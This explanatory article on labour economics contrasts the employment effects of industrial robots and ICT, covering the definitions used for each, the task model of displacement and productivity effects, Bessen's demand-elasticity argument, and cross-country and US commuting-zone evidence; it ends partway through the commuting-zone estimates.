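# Why Robots and Information Technology Affect Employment Differently

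## What counts as a robot, as information technology and as an employment effect

Economists who study how machines affect jobs often contrast industrial robots with information and communication technology (ICT). An industrial robot is, roughly, a programmable mechanical arm that welds, paints or lifts things in a factory. ICT is a much broader category that includes computers, communications equipment and software. The usual contrast is that robots replace workers in manual tasks and so have a fairly clear effect on labour demand (the amount of work that employers want to buy at a given wage), while ICT replaces some workers and assists others, so its effect is ambiguous. *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) likewise treats the evidence on robots and the evidence on ICT as separate bodies of work.

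The claim packs together five statements:

- Robots do manual tasks.
- By doing them, robots displace workers.
- The effect on labour demand is clear.
- ICT takes over some tasks and helps people with others.
- The effect of ICT on labour demand is therefore ambiguous.

Robots do manual tasks almost by definition. Whether they displace workers depends on who did those tasks before. Even if they do, labour demand may not fall, because a firm with lower costs may sell more and hire more. ICT can both raise and lower labour demand, but so can robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) models robots as lowering labour demand by taking over tasks (the displacement effect) and raising it by cutting costs (the productivity effect). If opposing forces are enough to make an effect ambiguous, the effect of robots is as ambiguous in theory as that of computers. Any difference must come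 from the sizes of these forces, which have to be measured.

### Industrial robots

Most research on robots and jobs relies on one dataset, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, has compiled since 1993. IFR's *Industrial robots* follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that users can program along at least three axes. The robot can be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and is used for automation in an industrial setting.

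Müller (2025) explains the terms in *World Robotics 2025*. "Automatically controlled" means the machine follows a program and nobody steers it by joystick or push-button. "Reprogrammable" means someone can change its motions without altering the hardware. A "multipurpose" machine can switch to a different application, though this may require changes to the hardware. A "manipulator" is a chain of segments that turn or slide against one another, and its axes are the directions in which it can move.

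The federation groups the work of these machines into handling materials and tending other machines, welding and soldering, painting and applying glue, cutting and grinding, and assembly. Handling includes packing and stacking goods on pallets. Looms, cranes, elevators and conveyor belts do not count as robots because, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, they have a single purpose, cannot be reprogrammed for other tasks, or need a human operator. So the power loom, which the Luddites smashed because they feared for their jobs, is not a robot. The category is much narrower than "machines that replace workers", so findings about robots don't necessarily apply to automation in general.

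The definition does not mention workers. The federation counts robots that move silicon wafers around a semiconductor plant whether or not a person ever carried those wafers by hand. Studies therefore have to show whether robots displace people, because the counts alone cannot.

Robot counts are rough. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, point out that each robot counts as one unit, whatever its size or quality, and that the robot itself makes up only about a third of the cost of a working installation. For nearly every country, the IFR estimates the number of robots in use by adding up twelve years of installations, assuming that every robot leaves service at the end of its twelfth year. According to Müller, a pilot study in 2000 suggested a working life closer to fifteen years, while some of today's cheap robots may last less than five. By this method,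 a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026).

### ICT capital

Statisticians define ICT as a group of assets that firms own, rather than by function, as they define robots. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles much of the comparative data, counts computer hardware, telecommunications equipment, and computer software and databases as ICT. It puts industrial robots in a separate category, "other machinery and equipment".

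All three process or carry information, but they have no common relation to workers. An invoicing program that takes over a clerk's work and a drawing program that an architect uses to design a house are added to the same total, each at its price. Hardware is an odd mixture too. The industrial classification that Müller reproduces puts laptops and cash machines in a single class of computer equipment. A robot count covers machines that do broadly similar things, whereas a sum of ICT capital measures how much money firms have tied up in information processing, and the same sum can reflect very different changes in people's work.

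Datasets also differ in what they count as information technology. Much European research uses EU KLEMS, a database of output, labour and capital by industry. *EUKLEMS & INTANProd* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2023) documents a version in which "tangible ICT" covers only hardware and telecommunications equipment. Software and databases are classed as intangible assets, along with research and development, so a researcher who uses only the tangible series leaves out most software. Germany and Denmark do not publish investment in information and communication equipment by industry, so the compilers estimate it from industry totals, earlier releases of the database and national sources.

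Renting makes measured ICT capital a poorer guide to how much computing a firm uses. A firm that once bought servers may now pay for cloud computing, which is computing power and software used over a network. The UN's *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international national-accounts standard, treats most such payments as purchases of services. A software licence of more than a year counts as an asset, but a shorter one generally does not. So a firm can use more computing every year while its measured ICT capital shrinks.

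A study that includes both technologies has to compare unlike quantities. For example, *Robots, ICT and employment* (Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) measures robots as the change in their number per 100 employees, and ICT as yearly investment divided by the previous year's stock of fixed assets. The robot measure is based on the number of machines per person, while the ICT measure is a ratio of two amounts of money, so "one more robot" has no natural ICT equivalent.

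### Tasks and the jobs they make up

Economists break jobs into tasks to describe what a machine replaces. A task is a unit of work that produces something and that a worker or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A task is routine if it follows explicit rules that someone could write as a program, and non-routine if it does not. It is also either manual, if it consists of movement or handling, or cognitive, if it consists of processing information.

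| | Manual | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Spot welder on a car line; packer | Payroll clerk; bookkeeper |
| **Non-routine** | Hotel cleaner; plumber | Research scientist; manager |

"Routine" here means that a task can be reduced to rules and programmed, not that it is dull or repetitive. A hotel cleaner does much the same thing in forty rooms a day, but each room is untidy in its own way, and rules that cover all of them are hard to write. The occupations are only typical of their cells. A bookkeeper who spends the morning entering receipts and the afternoon talking a client out of a bad loan works in two cells, and a program that takes over the receipts leaves the bookkeeper the work with the client. Tasks can also move between cells, because a task becomes routine once somebody finds a way to program it.

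Industrial robots, as the IFR defines them, mostly do routine manual tasks. ICT is not tied to one type of task in this way, since payroll software does routine cognitive work and scientists, whose main tasks are non-routine, also use computers.

### Replacing and enabling technologies

*Robots, ICT and EU employment*, a post from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, relies on the difference between replacing technologies, which take over tasks that workers used to do, and enabling technologies, which make workers more productive in tasks they keep. A welding robot is a replacing technology because it guides the torch along the seam, which a welder used to do. A researcher's laptop is an enabling technology because the researcher still chooses the question, reads and writes, but does each of these faster. Bruegel classifies industrial robots as replacing technologies and ICT as potentially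 either.

The labels "replacing" and "enabling" apply better to uses of a machine than to the machine itself. A researcher's laptop can also run accounting software that does sums a bookkeeper used to do. Robots can enable workers too. Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, can hold a heavy part while a worker fastens it, and by the IFR's count they made up 9.9% of new industrial robots in 2022. It is still reasonable to expect more replacement from a stock of robots than from a stock of computers, but the difference is in the proportion of uses that replace workers.

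Enabling technologies can also eliminate jobs. If laptops let nine researchers do the work of ten, and the laboratory has no more research it wants done, it cuts one post. Hötte and colleagues would count this under their "replacement effect", which covers any fall in the labour a firm needs for a given output. For Acemoglu and Restrepo, displacement happens only when a machine takes over a task. Both definitions cover the welding robot, but only the first covers the laptop, so researchers could draw different conclusions from the same facts about whether computers replace labour. The narrower definition is more helpful here because it separates jobs lost when a machine takes over a task from jobs lost when better tools let fewer people do the same work.

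### Whose employment, and which outcome

Suppose two firms make the same product. Each employs 100 people and sells 1,000 units a year. Firm A buys robots and now needs only 60 workers per 1,000 units. It cuts its price, takes customers from Firm B, and attracts some buyers who previously bought nothing. (The figures are invented.)

| | Units before | Workers before | Units after | Workers after |
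|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, with robots | 1,000 | 100 | 1,800 | 108 |
| Firm B, without robots | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Industry | 2,000 | 200 | 2,300 | 158 |

Firm A would have needed 180 people to make its 1,800 units by the old method, so the robots do the work of 72. Yet employment at Firm A rises by 8. Employment in the industry falls by 42, and all the lost jobs are at the firm that bought no robots. A survey of robot buyers would find job growth while an industry study would find job losses, and both would be correct. Hötte and colleagues warn that studies of a limited set of firms or industries miss jobs that technology creates elsewhere. Such studies can just as easily miss job losses elsewhere.

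The count changes again for the region. Regional employment stays the same if the 42 people find work in local shops and hospitals, but if they stay out of work and spend less, the shops may cut staff too. The national count must also include jobs supported by customers in other regions, who now pay less for the product and spend the difference on something else, and by owners spending their profits. These additions can be large. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot lowers employment by about six workers in the commuting zone where it is installed (an area within which people both live and work), but by about 3.3 workers in the United States as a whole. Unlike the local figure, the national one requires extra assumptions about how the zones trade with one another.

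Studies also report outcomes other than employment. Wages can fall while everybody keeps a job, and a head count would not show it. Labour's share of income, the part of an industry's value added that goes to workers, can fall even when jobs and wages do not. If an industry with $100 of value added pays $60 of it to workers, and robots raise value added to $120 while the wage bill stays at $60, labour's share drops from 60% to 50% although nobody is worse off in money terms. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, displacement always lowers labour's share in the automating industry, but the industry's employment can rise or fall. A fall in labour's share is therefore decent evidence that machines have taken over tasks, but it only weakly suggests that there is less work.

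### Exposure and instrumental variables

The IFR counts robots by country and industry, and nobody counts them town by town. To compare regions, researchers calculate how many robots each one should have gained, given what its industries were doing. This is the region's exposure:

*exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local employment × the rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)*

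If robots in car-making rise by 20 per thousand workers and no other industry adopts any, a region with 10% of its workers in car-making has an exposure of 0.10 × 20 = 2 robots per thousand workers. A region with 1% has an exposure of 0.2. These figures are predictions, so the first region's exposure is still 2 even if its local car plant installs no robots. Bruegel's researchers apply the same idea to ICT capital.

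Acemoglu and Restrepo correct the rise in robots per worker for output growth, because an industry that doubles its output may double its robots without automating anything new. They subtract the growth rate of output times the initial number of robots per worker. If an industry starts with 10 robots per thousand workers, gains 12 more and raises output by 20%, the corrected rise is 12 − 0.2 × 10 = 10. The correction makes little difference for 1993 to 2007 because most industries had so few robots at the start.

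They also divide by the number of workers in a fixed base year, 1990. If they divided by current employment, an industry that lost workers for an unrelated reason would have more robots per worker without having bought any, and robots would appear to be associated with job losses. Bosone and colleagues, who use current employment, acknowledge this problem and report that the plain change in the number of robots leads to the same qualitative conclusions.

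Measuring exposure to robots does not show whether robots caused a change in employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of American carmakers that buy robots because their unions have pushed up wages. The high wages might have reduced employment even without the robots, but someone making a simple comparison would attribute the job losses to the robots. A recession in Detroit would create a similar problem because it would affect both employment there and the carmakers' decisions about robots.

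One way around this is an instrumental variable, a third quantity that moves with robot adoption but can affect local employment only through it. Researchers use it to predict adoption, then measure how employment varies with the predicted part alone. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the spread of robots through the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics. A wage dispute in Michigan gives a Swedish factory no reason to buy robots, so when an industry adopts them in both Europe and the United States, the likelier reason is that robots got better at that industry's work. For this measure, they use each region's mix of industries in 1970, before robots could have altered it.

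The method fails if something else affected the same industries in Europe and America at the same time. Competition from Chinese imports is the obvious candidate, and Acemoglu and Restrepo control for it. They also find that employment and wages in the exposed regions did not trend differently from those elsewhere between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread widely. This rules out a long decline already under way, but not a shock that arrived at the same time as the robots.

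## How a machine can lower or raise the demand for labour

Whether a machine's displacement effect exceeds its productivity effect depends mostly on how much the machine reduces costs and how buyers respond to lower prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain this with the model they use for their robot estimates, in which robots and workers compete for tasks.

### The task model step by step

To make a car, a factory has to cut, weld, paint, fit the seats, inspect the car and so on. The model places these tasks on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that every car needs all of them in fixed proportions, so extra welding cannot make up for missing paint. Robots can do only the tasks from 0 up to a threshold, θ (theta), while workers can do any task. If θ is 0.2, robots can do a fifth of the tasks. The industry also uses other capital, such as buildings and presses. Tasks make up a share α (alpha) of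 the industry's costs, which Acemoglu and Restrepo put at 0.67, and the other capital makes up the rest.

An advance in robotics raises θ. Firms then use robots in the newly automatable tasks only if this is cheaper, and the saving per task is

*π = 1 − (cost of the task done by robots ÷ cost of the task done by workers)*

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of three people. Suppose it costs $63 an hour to run (an invented figure). Where workers earn $30 an hour, the robot replaces $90 of wages, and the saving as a share of those wages, π, is 30%, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo use. Where workers earn $22, it replaces $66 and π is less than 5%. Where they earn $20, the firm keeps its workers because three of them cost $60 an hour, less than the robot.

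For a small advance in robotics, employment in the industry changes by

*d ln L = −dθ/(1−θ) + (1/α) d ln Y − (σ + 1/α − 1) d ln P*

Here "d ln" means a small proportional change, so d ln L = −0.05 means that employment, L, falls by 5%.

The term −dθ/(1−θ) is the displacement effect, which is never positive. Here dθ is the newly automated share of tasks, and 1−θ is the share workers did before. If robots already do 20% of the tasks and take over another 4%, workers lose 4 of their 80 percentage points, or 5% of their work.

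The term (1/α) d ln Y is the productivity effect, where Y is the total output of the local economy. Cheaper production raises incomes, people buy more of everything, and the industry needs more workers for the tasks that robots can't do. The factor 1/α appears because the model holds the stock of other capital fixed, so the industry needs about 1.5% more task work to get 1% more output from the same buildings and presses.

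The last term is the composition effect. P is the industry's price relative to other prices, and σ (sigma) measures how readily buyers switch between the products of different industries. Automation lowers P, so d ln P is negative and the whole term is positive. The industry gains customers from other industries, so it needs more people for its remaining tasks.

Suppose robots take over 5% of the tasks in an industry that had no robots, and cut the cost of each by 30%. The displacement effect is −5%. The industry's relative price falls by about 1% (0.67 × 0.3 × 5%). With σ at 1, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo choose, this adds 1.5% to employment, so the industry's employment falls by 3.5% relative to other industries. Total output would have to rise by 2.3% to offset that fall, but if the industry is a tenth of the local economy, the savings are worth only about 0.1% of total output. Under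 the general condition Acemoglu and Restrepo derive for this comparison between industries, displacement outweighs the price effect whenever σ is below about 4.5, at their parameter values.

The composition effect mostly cancels out across a region, because the customers one industry gains are lost by others. It matters only if automation shifts spending towards industries that use more or less labour than average. Acemoglu and Restrepo find a correlation of just 0.1 between an industry's labour share in 1992 and its later use of robots, so this shift was probably small. The change in a region's total demand for labour therefore depends mainly on whether the displacement effect or the productivity effect is larger.

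### Small savings and large savings

A robot that replaces workers but barely lowers costs reduces employment, because output and incomes hardly rise and people buy little more than before. If the robot lowers costs a lot, it displaces just as many workers but also raises output and incomes substantially, so employment can rise.

The simplest version of the model has one region without trade, no robots at the start, and a constant price for robots however many firms buy. If households don't choose to work less as they get richer, employment rises when π is greater than 1 − α, which is about a third when α is 0.67. The 30% saving that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume is just below this threshold. The threshold is higher if robots become more expensive as firms order more of them, because the price rise offsets part of the gain.

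*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls machines that save little "so-so technologies". One example is automated customer service, which has displaced human representatives although most people consider it poor. On this view, mediocre machines threaten jobs more than brilliant ones. Because π depends on the wage, the same machine may raise labour demand where workers are scarce and expensive but lower it where they are plentiful and cheap.

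Capital deepening, an increase in the economy's ordinary capital, displaces no workers in this model. If a region acquires more buildings and presses while θ stays the same, workers keep all their tasks. The extra equipment makes their labour worth more to firms, so wages and employment rise. The same is true when a faster welding robot replaces an older one. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, gives the example of a factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor.

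This result follows from how the model classifies capital. Ordinary capital enters production separately from tasks, so it cannot take over any of them. A conveyor belt counts as ordinary capital, although the first one in a warehouse may well have replaced porters. Computers are even harder to classify, because ICT capital mixes capital deepening with automation.

The result also depends on the assumption that the stock of other capital is fixed. Restrepo shows that if firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost, and markets are competitive, automation must raise the average wage. Some groups of workers can still lose, but only if the cost savings from automation are small and the displaced workers can't easily move to other tasks. So whether robots can make workers poorer on average depends partly on capital being slow to adjust, which is more plausible over five years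 than over fifty.

### One industry, two machines

A hypothetical industry illustrates how a typical robot might differ from a typical computing tool. Its product costs $100 to make, including $60 for labour. Wages stay fixed, and competition forces firms to pass all savings on to buyers.

Robots take over a fifth of the tasks and do them 30% more cheaply. They replace $12 of labour per unit at a cost of $8.40, which lowers the product's price from $100 to $96.40. Labour per unit falls by 20%, so the industry has to sell 25% more units to keep all its workers (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). A 3.6% price cut raises sales that much only if the elasticity of demand is about 6, meaning that each 1% cut in price raises sales by about 6%.

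Suppose that, instead of robots, the industry gets a nearly free program that lets every worker make 25% more. Labour cost per unit falls by the same 20%, from $60 to $48, but there is no machine to pay for. The product now costs $88 to make, so the price falls by 12%. An elasticity of about 1.75 is enough to keep everyone employed.

The gap comes from the cost of the machine. A costly tool or a very cheap robot narrows it:

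| Machine | Machine cost per unit | Fall in labour per unit | Fall in price | Elasticity needed to keep all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 30% cheaper than workers | $8.40 | 20% | 3.6% | 6.1 |
| Robot, 90% cheaper than workers | $1.20 | 20% | 10.8% | 1.95 |
| Tool, nearly free | $0 | 20% | 12% | 1.75 |
| Tool, moderately priced | $4.00 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 |
| Tool, expensive | $8.40 | 20% | 3.6% | 6.1 |

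Restrepo's equation for employment in a firm or industry leads to a rule of thumb. For small steps of automation, with tasks in fixed proportions, the elasticity needed is 1 ÷ (labour's share of cost × π). For the ordinary robot, that is 1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.3), or about 5.6. A free tool saves the whole cost of the labour it replaces, so π is 1 and the elasticity needed is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. The table's figures are slightly higher because they are for larger changes.

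An elasticity of 6 is high for an industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the products of different industries, and of 5 between versions of the same product from different regions. One region or firm that automates alone might therefore keep most of its jobs by taking customers from its competitors, as Firm A did in the earlier example, but a whole industry that automates at once has no such competitors. The required elasticity also rises if firms keep part of the savings as profit. If they pass on only half, the ordinary robot lowers the price by 1.8%, and the industry needs an elasticity of about 12.

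The ordinary robot and the expensive tool cost the industry the same, save the same amount of labour and lower the price equally, but they affect individual workers differently. The robot may take all of the welders' work and none of the inspectors', while the tool reduces the hours needed from everyone by a fifth. Knowing that a technology replaces workers in certain tasks therefore helps predict who will lose work more than how many jobs will be lost.

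### When demand runs out

A tool that makes workers more productive can reduce an industry's employment, even if it is free and takes over no tasks, when buyers don't want much more of the product at a lower price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, models the case in which labour is the only cost. If each worker makes A units and the wage is w, competition pushes the price down to w/A. Employment is the quantity that buyers want at that price, divided by A. A 1% rise in A lowers the price by 1%, raises sales by ε%, where ε is the elasticity of demand, and reduces labour per unit by 1%. Employment therefore changes by (ε − 1)%, so it grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if ε is below 1.

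Bessen uses this to explain why American textile, steel and car factories added jobs for decades while becoming much more productive, and later shed them. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans came to use a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more people. By 1958 the makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers. In 2011 they employed 16,000. Over the same years, primary steel went from more than 500,000 production workers to 100,000. Bessen's rough estimates of the elasticity of demand fall far below 1 in all three industries:

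| Industry | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen explains the fall by supposing that people have many uses for a product and value some more than others. Suppose the values of different uses for cloth are spread evenly from $0 to $10 a yard. At $8 a yard, people buy cloth only for the top 20% of uses. A 10% price cut, to $7.20, extends this to the top 28%, so sales rise by 40% and the elasticity is 4. At $2 a yard, people already buy for 80% of uses. A 10% cut, to $1.80, extends this to 82%, so sales rise by only 2.5% and the elasticity is 0.25. Bessen proves that the elasticity also falls from above 1 to below 1 for several other common distributions of value. This fits the history he describes in *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*.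 The average adult had one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century, and most people had full closets by the middle of the twentieth.

Demand explains only part of the later job losses. Actual employment drops below the model's predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, which Bessen attributes to globalisation. The textile mills are also not a clear-cut example of an enabling technology. Bessen treats their machines as making workers more productive, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo count early spinning and weaving machines as automation that displaced artisans. But the mills need fewer workers whenever labour per yard falls faster than sales rise, whether the machines take over some of the workers' tasks or help with all of them.

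Bessen also uses this history to argue against the idea that so-so technologies explain job losses. In textiles and steel, productivity grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling, so slow productivity growth can't explain why employment began to fall. But productivity here means output per worker, which doesn't measure how much prices fall. In the worked example, the ordinary robot and the free program both raise output per worker by 25%, yet the robot lowers the price by 3.6% and the program lowers it by 12%. In textiles and steel, though, the savings clearly did reach buyers. Between 1810 and 2011, output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold, and the price after inflation fell by a factor of roughly a thousand. Bessen's explanation is therefore the better one for these industries, although it doesn't show that small savings are harmless elsewhere.

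Restrepo objects that demand elasticities get too much attention in discussions of total employment, because they determine how spending moves between firms and industries, which has no clear effect on the total. When cloth becomes cheap and people have enough of it, they spend the savings on something else, which also takes labour to produce. Both economists can be right, because the elasticity of demand for cloth determines how many jobs there are in the mills, while national employment depends on how people spend the savings and whether former mill workers can do the work this spending creates. Bessen, too, expects the jobs lost in some industries to reappear in others, though he expects the move to be difficult for workers.

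### New tasks

If machines only took over existing tasks, people would have fewer and fewer left to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, add a second kind of innovation, which creates new tasks that people do better than machines. The scale of tasks now runs from N − 1 to N, and machines do those up to I. Automation raises I. A new task raises N, which adds work for people at the top of the scale and removes an old task from the bottom. In the simplest case, labour's share of income is N − I. If automation raises I by 0.05 while new tasks raise N by 0.05, labour's share does not change.

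The reinstatement effect is the increase in labour demand that comes from new tasks. In the model, new tasks always have this effect because they raise output and give people a larger share of the work. This is partly true by definition, because the model counts only new tasks in which people have the advantage. Some new tasks go straight to machines, and Acemoglu and Restrepo give automated detection as an example.

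Acemoglu and Restrepo offer job titles as evidence that new tasks matter. In 2000, about 70% of American computer software developers had job titles that were new. Between 1980 and 2015, occupations whose share of new titles was 10 percentage points higher grew about 0.41% faster a year. From this, they calculate that the extra growth of occupations with new titles accounts for about 60% of the roughly 50 million jobs the United States added. The direction of cause is uncertain, however, because growth may itself lead an occupation to split into specialities and acquire new titles.

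Displacement and reinstatement both occurred as American farming mechanised. Between 1850 and 1910, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, labour's share of the value produced in agriculture, then about a third of the economy, fell from 33% to 17%. Yet total labour demand rose, because production moved towards industry, which was more labour-intensive, and because labour's share within industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) interpret the move towards industry as a composition effect and the rise in labour's share within industry as a sign of new tasks, such as factory and later clerical work.

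The same article estimates both effects for the whole American economy. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so they nearly cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement was stronger and reinstatement weaker, and together they reduced labour demand by about 10% over the period. Labour demand here means the total wage bill per head of population, not the number of jobs.

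Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement and reinstatement from labour's share of income in each industry, without observing machines or tasks directly. They take the change in that share and subtract the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain. They call a negative remainder displacement and a positive one reinstatement. Anything else that moved labour's share, such as a change in workers' bargaining power, would be counted as one or the other. The near-perfect balance between the two before 1987 therefore suggests, but can't establish, that new tasks offset automation.

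The 2018 model gives a theoretical reason to expect some balance between automation and the creation of new tasks for people. In the model, automation makes labour cheaper relative to what it produces, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to create new tasks. After a chance burst of automation, employment and labour's share gradually return to their earlier levels. If automation has become permanently easier than creating new tasks, they settle at a lower level. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages, nobody has a reason to create new tasks, and machines eventually do everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare this last outcome to the fate of horses, which had no advantage in the new tasks created in the twentieth century.

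### What the theory predicts

*Tasks At Work* (2025), a review of the task model, separates four things that a technology can do. Their predicted effects on labour demand across the economy, following Acemoglu and Restrepo, are:

| What the technology does | Does it take tasks from workers? | Effect on total labour demand |
|---|---|---|
| Automates tasks | Yes | Up or down |
| Makes workers more productive in their tasks | No | Up, under plausible conditions |
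| Makes capital more productive in its tasks | No | Up |
| Creates new tasks for people | No | Up |

The "plausible conditions" concern how easily firms can substitute between labour and capital. If substitution is very difficult, workers who become more productive soon run short of machines to work with, and firms need fewer workers. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a way that a technology that only assists workers can reduce employment.

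A robot that takes over work people used to do belongs in the first row. In theory, this displacement reduces employment, but the net effect could be positive or negative, depending on the savings, on demand and on how easily workers can move. ICT can belong in any of the four rows. Restrepo notes that computers brought software that automates office work but also made new products and services possible. Theory therefore can't predict even how much displacement ICT as a whole will cause unless we specify what the computers do.

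Small changes in a model's assumptions can determine whether automation raises or lowers employment. Two models by the same authors, from 2018 and 2020, describe automation in nearly the same way. In the 2018 model, automation always reduces employment, even in the long run, when capital has adjusted and wages have risen. In the 2020 model, it can raise employment if the savings are large enough.

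Most of these models also compare an economy before a technology arrives with the same economy after everyone has adjusted. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, displaced workers in reality go through spells of unemployment, lack the skills for the available jobs, or face wages that don't adjust. A model can correctly predict that total employment will recover but leave out the years a welder spends out of work.

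## Which workers robots replace, and what happened in American labour markets

The task model predicts that workers whose tasks robots can do will lose work, but it does not settle whether robots lower total employment. So far, these workers have mostly been people who repeat the same physical operation in a place engineers can control.

### Which industries use robots

Robots can do a larger share of the work in a car plant than in a clothing factory. A robot repeats a programmed movement, which works well when the same part arrives in the same position every time, as a car body does on an assembly line. Cloth stretches and folds, so someone sewing a shirt has to adjust each piece by feel. *The Rise of Robots and the Fall of Routine Jobs* (de Vries, Gentile and colleagues, 2020) gives roughly this explanation for the difference.

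Carmakers had 38% of all industrial robots in the IFR data that Acemoglu and Restrepo use, which end in 2014. Electronics had another 15%, plastics and chemicals 10%, and metal products 7%. Textiles, furniture and paper added few robots in either Europe or the United States. The same industries added the most robots in both places, so the type of work probably explains the pattern better than any one country's unions or trade policy.

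Wages matter too, because a robot is only worth buying if it costs less than the workers it replaces. In 2015, according to de Vries and colleagues, the Chinese and German car industries had almost the same number of robots, about 50,000 and 48,500. But China's car industry employed 6.8 million people and Germany's 965,000, so China had about 7 robots per thousand workers and Germany about 50.

### Routine manual jobs in 37 countries

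De Vries and colleagues test whether industries that adopted more robots moved away from routine manual jobs. Their data cover 19 industries in 37 countries from 2005 to 2015, which gives 700 country-industry pairs, such as car-making in Germany. Over the decade, the average pair went from 2.2 to 5.0 robots per thousand workers, and the share of its workers in routine manual jobs fell by 4 percentage points.

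They give each pair a rank between 0 and 1 according to how much its robots per thousand workers increased, relative to the average for its country. They use ranks because a few industries added so many robots that they would otherwise dominate the results. They then compare the ranks with changes in the mix of jobs. The table shows the estimated difference between the highest and lowest ranks, in percentage points of the industry's employment:

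| Type of job | Simple comparison | With an instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | −4.9 | −11.9 |
| Routine cognitive | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Non-routine manual | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Non-routine cognitive | +5.5 | +15.2 |

Only the figures for routine manual and non-routine cognitive jobs are statistically significant. Robots therefore seem to replace the kind of work that their definition suggests, but not routine office work. The rise in the share of non-routine cognitive jobs is weaker evidence that robots help engineers and managers, because that share would also rise if factories dismissed assemblers and kept the same number of engineers.

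The instrumental variable is the share of each industry's American working hours in 1980 that was spent in occupations robots could at least partly take over by 2012. De Vries and colleagues suggest two reasons why using it more than doubles the estimate. One is that robot counts are inaccurate, which pushes the simple estimate towards zero. The other is that the instrument varies only by industry, so it may pick up worldwide industry trends unrelated to robots. The larger estimate is better if inaccurate counts are the main reason, but too large if industry trends are.

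The relationship between robots and routine jobs comes almost entirely from high-income countries. For all routine jobs together, the simple estimate is −5.5 points in those countries and about −1.5 in emerging and formerly communist ones. This fits the idea that robots replace workers where wages are high, although it might also reflect how few robots the poorer countries had.

How routine the work is seems to matter even among factory workers. Routine manual workers are mostly blue-collar, so robots might instead be replacing factory workers whether or not their tasks are routine. But for 24 countries, the data divide production workers into seven occupations, and when de Vries and colleagues give more weight to the more routine ones, the estimated decline roughly doubles, from 3.1 points to 6.6.

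Industries that adopted more robots after 2005 were already losing routine jobs between 2000 and 2005, though the link with robot adoption was weaker. Robots may have caused part of this earlier decline, since some of these industries already had them, but the industries may also have been losing routine jobs for other reasons. Robots and the study's control variables together explain only about 2% of the variation in how the routine share changed, so robots are only one of many influences.

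None of this shows that the industries employed fewer people. If a factory with 40 assemblers and 60 other workers hires ten more engineers, the assemblers' share falls from 40% to 36%, though nobody has lost a job. De Vries and colleagues also estimate the effect on employment itself, and find that it grew 0.35 percentage points a year more slowly in the highest-ranked industries than in the lowest-ranked, with a standard error of 0.73. The standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, which here means between 1.8 points a year slower and 1.1 points faster. Growing 1.8 points a year more slowly would leave an industry about 16% smaller after a decade than it would otherwise have been, so the estimate doesn't show an effect on total employment but doesn't rule out a large one.

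### Comparing 722 local labour markets

Acemoglu and Restrepo study how robots affect employment by comparing 722 commuting zones across the mainland United States. They calculate each zone's exposure to robots from the spread of robots through 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing, and compare it with changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. They stop in 2007 to keep the recession that followed from distorting the results.

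Exposure rose by less than 0.7 robots per thousand workers in many parts of the country, but by between five and ten in parts of Texas and the old industrial belt around the Great Lakes. It rose by about one robot per thousand workers more in Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile of zones, than in Omaha, at the 25th. Integrators, the firms that install and maintain robots, are more common in exposed zones, which is indirect evidence that those zones did get more robots.

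Acemoglu and Restrepo measure employment by the employment-to-population ratio, here the percentage of people who have a salaried job in the private sector. For wages, they follow the average hourly pay of each of 250 groups defined by age, sex, education and race. A single average for all workers could rise simply because the worst-paid people had lost their jobs and dropped out of the calculation.

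The estimates also adjust for differences between zones in population, education, the size of the manufacturing sector, competition from Chinese imports and the number of routine jobs. Leaving out one of the adjustments, for textile mills and printing works, makes the employment estimate about 30% smaller, though still negative. These industries had few robots but lost many jobs to foreign competition and digital media. Without the adjustment, zones full of textile mills look like places that did badly with few robots, which hides part of the effect of robots elsewhere.

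The estimate takes two steps, because exposure comes from European data:

- A zone whose European-based exposure is higher by one robot per thousand workers has a fall in its employment ratio that is larger by 0.448 percentage points.
- The same zone's exposure based on American robot data is higher by 1.15 robots per thousand workers. Dividing 0.448 by 1.15 gives 0.39 percentage points for each additional American robot per thousand workers.

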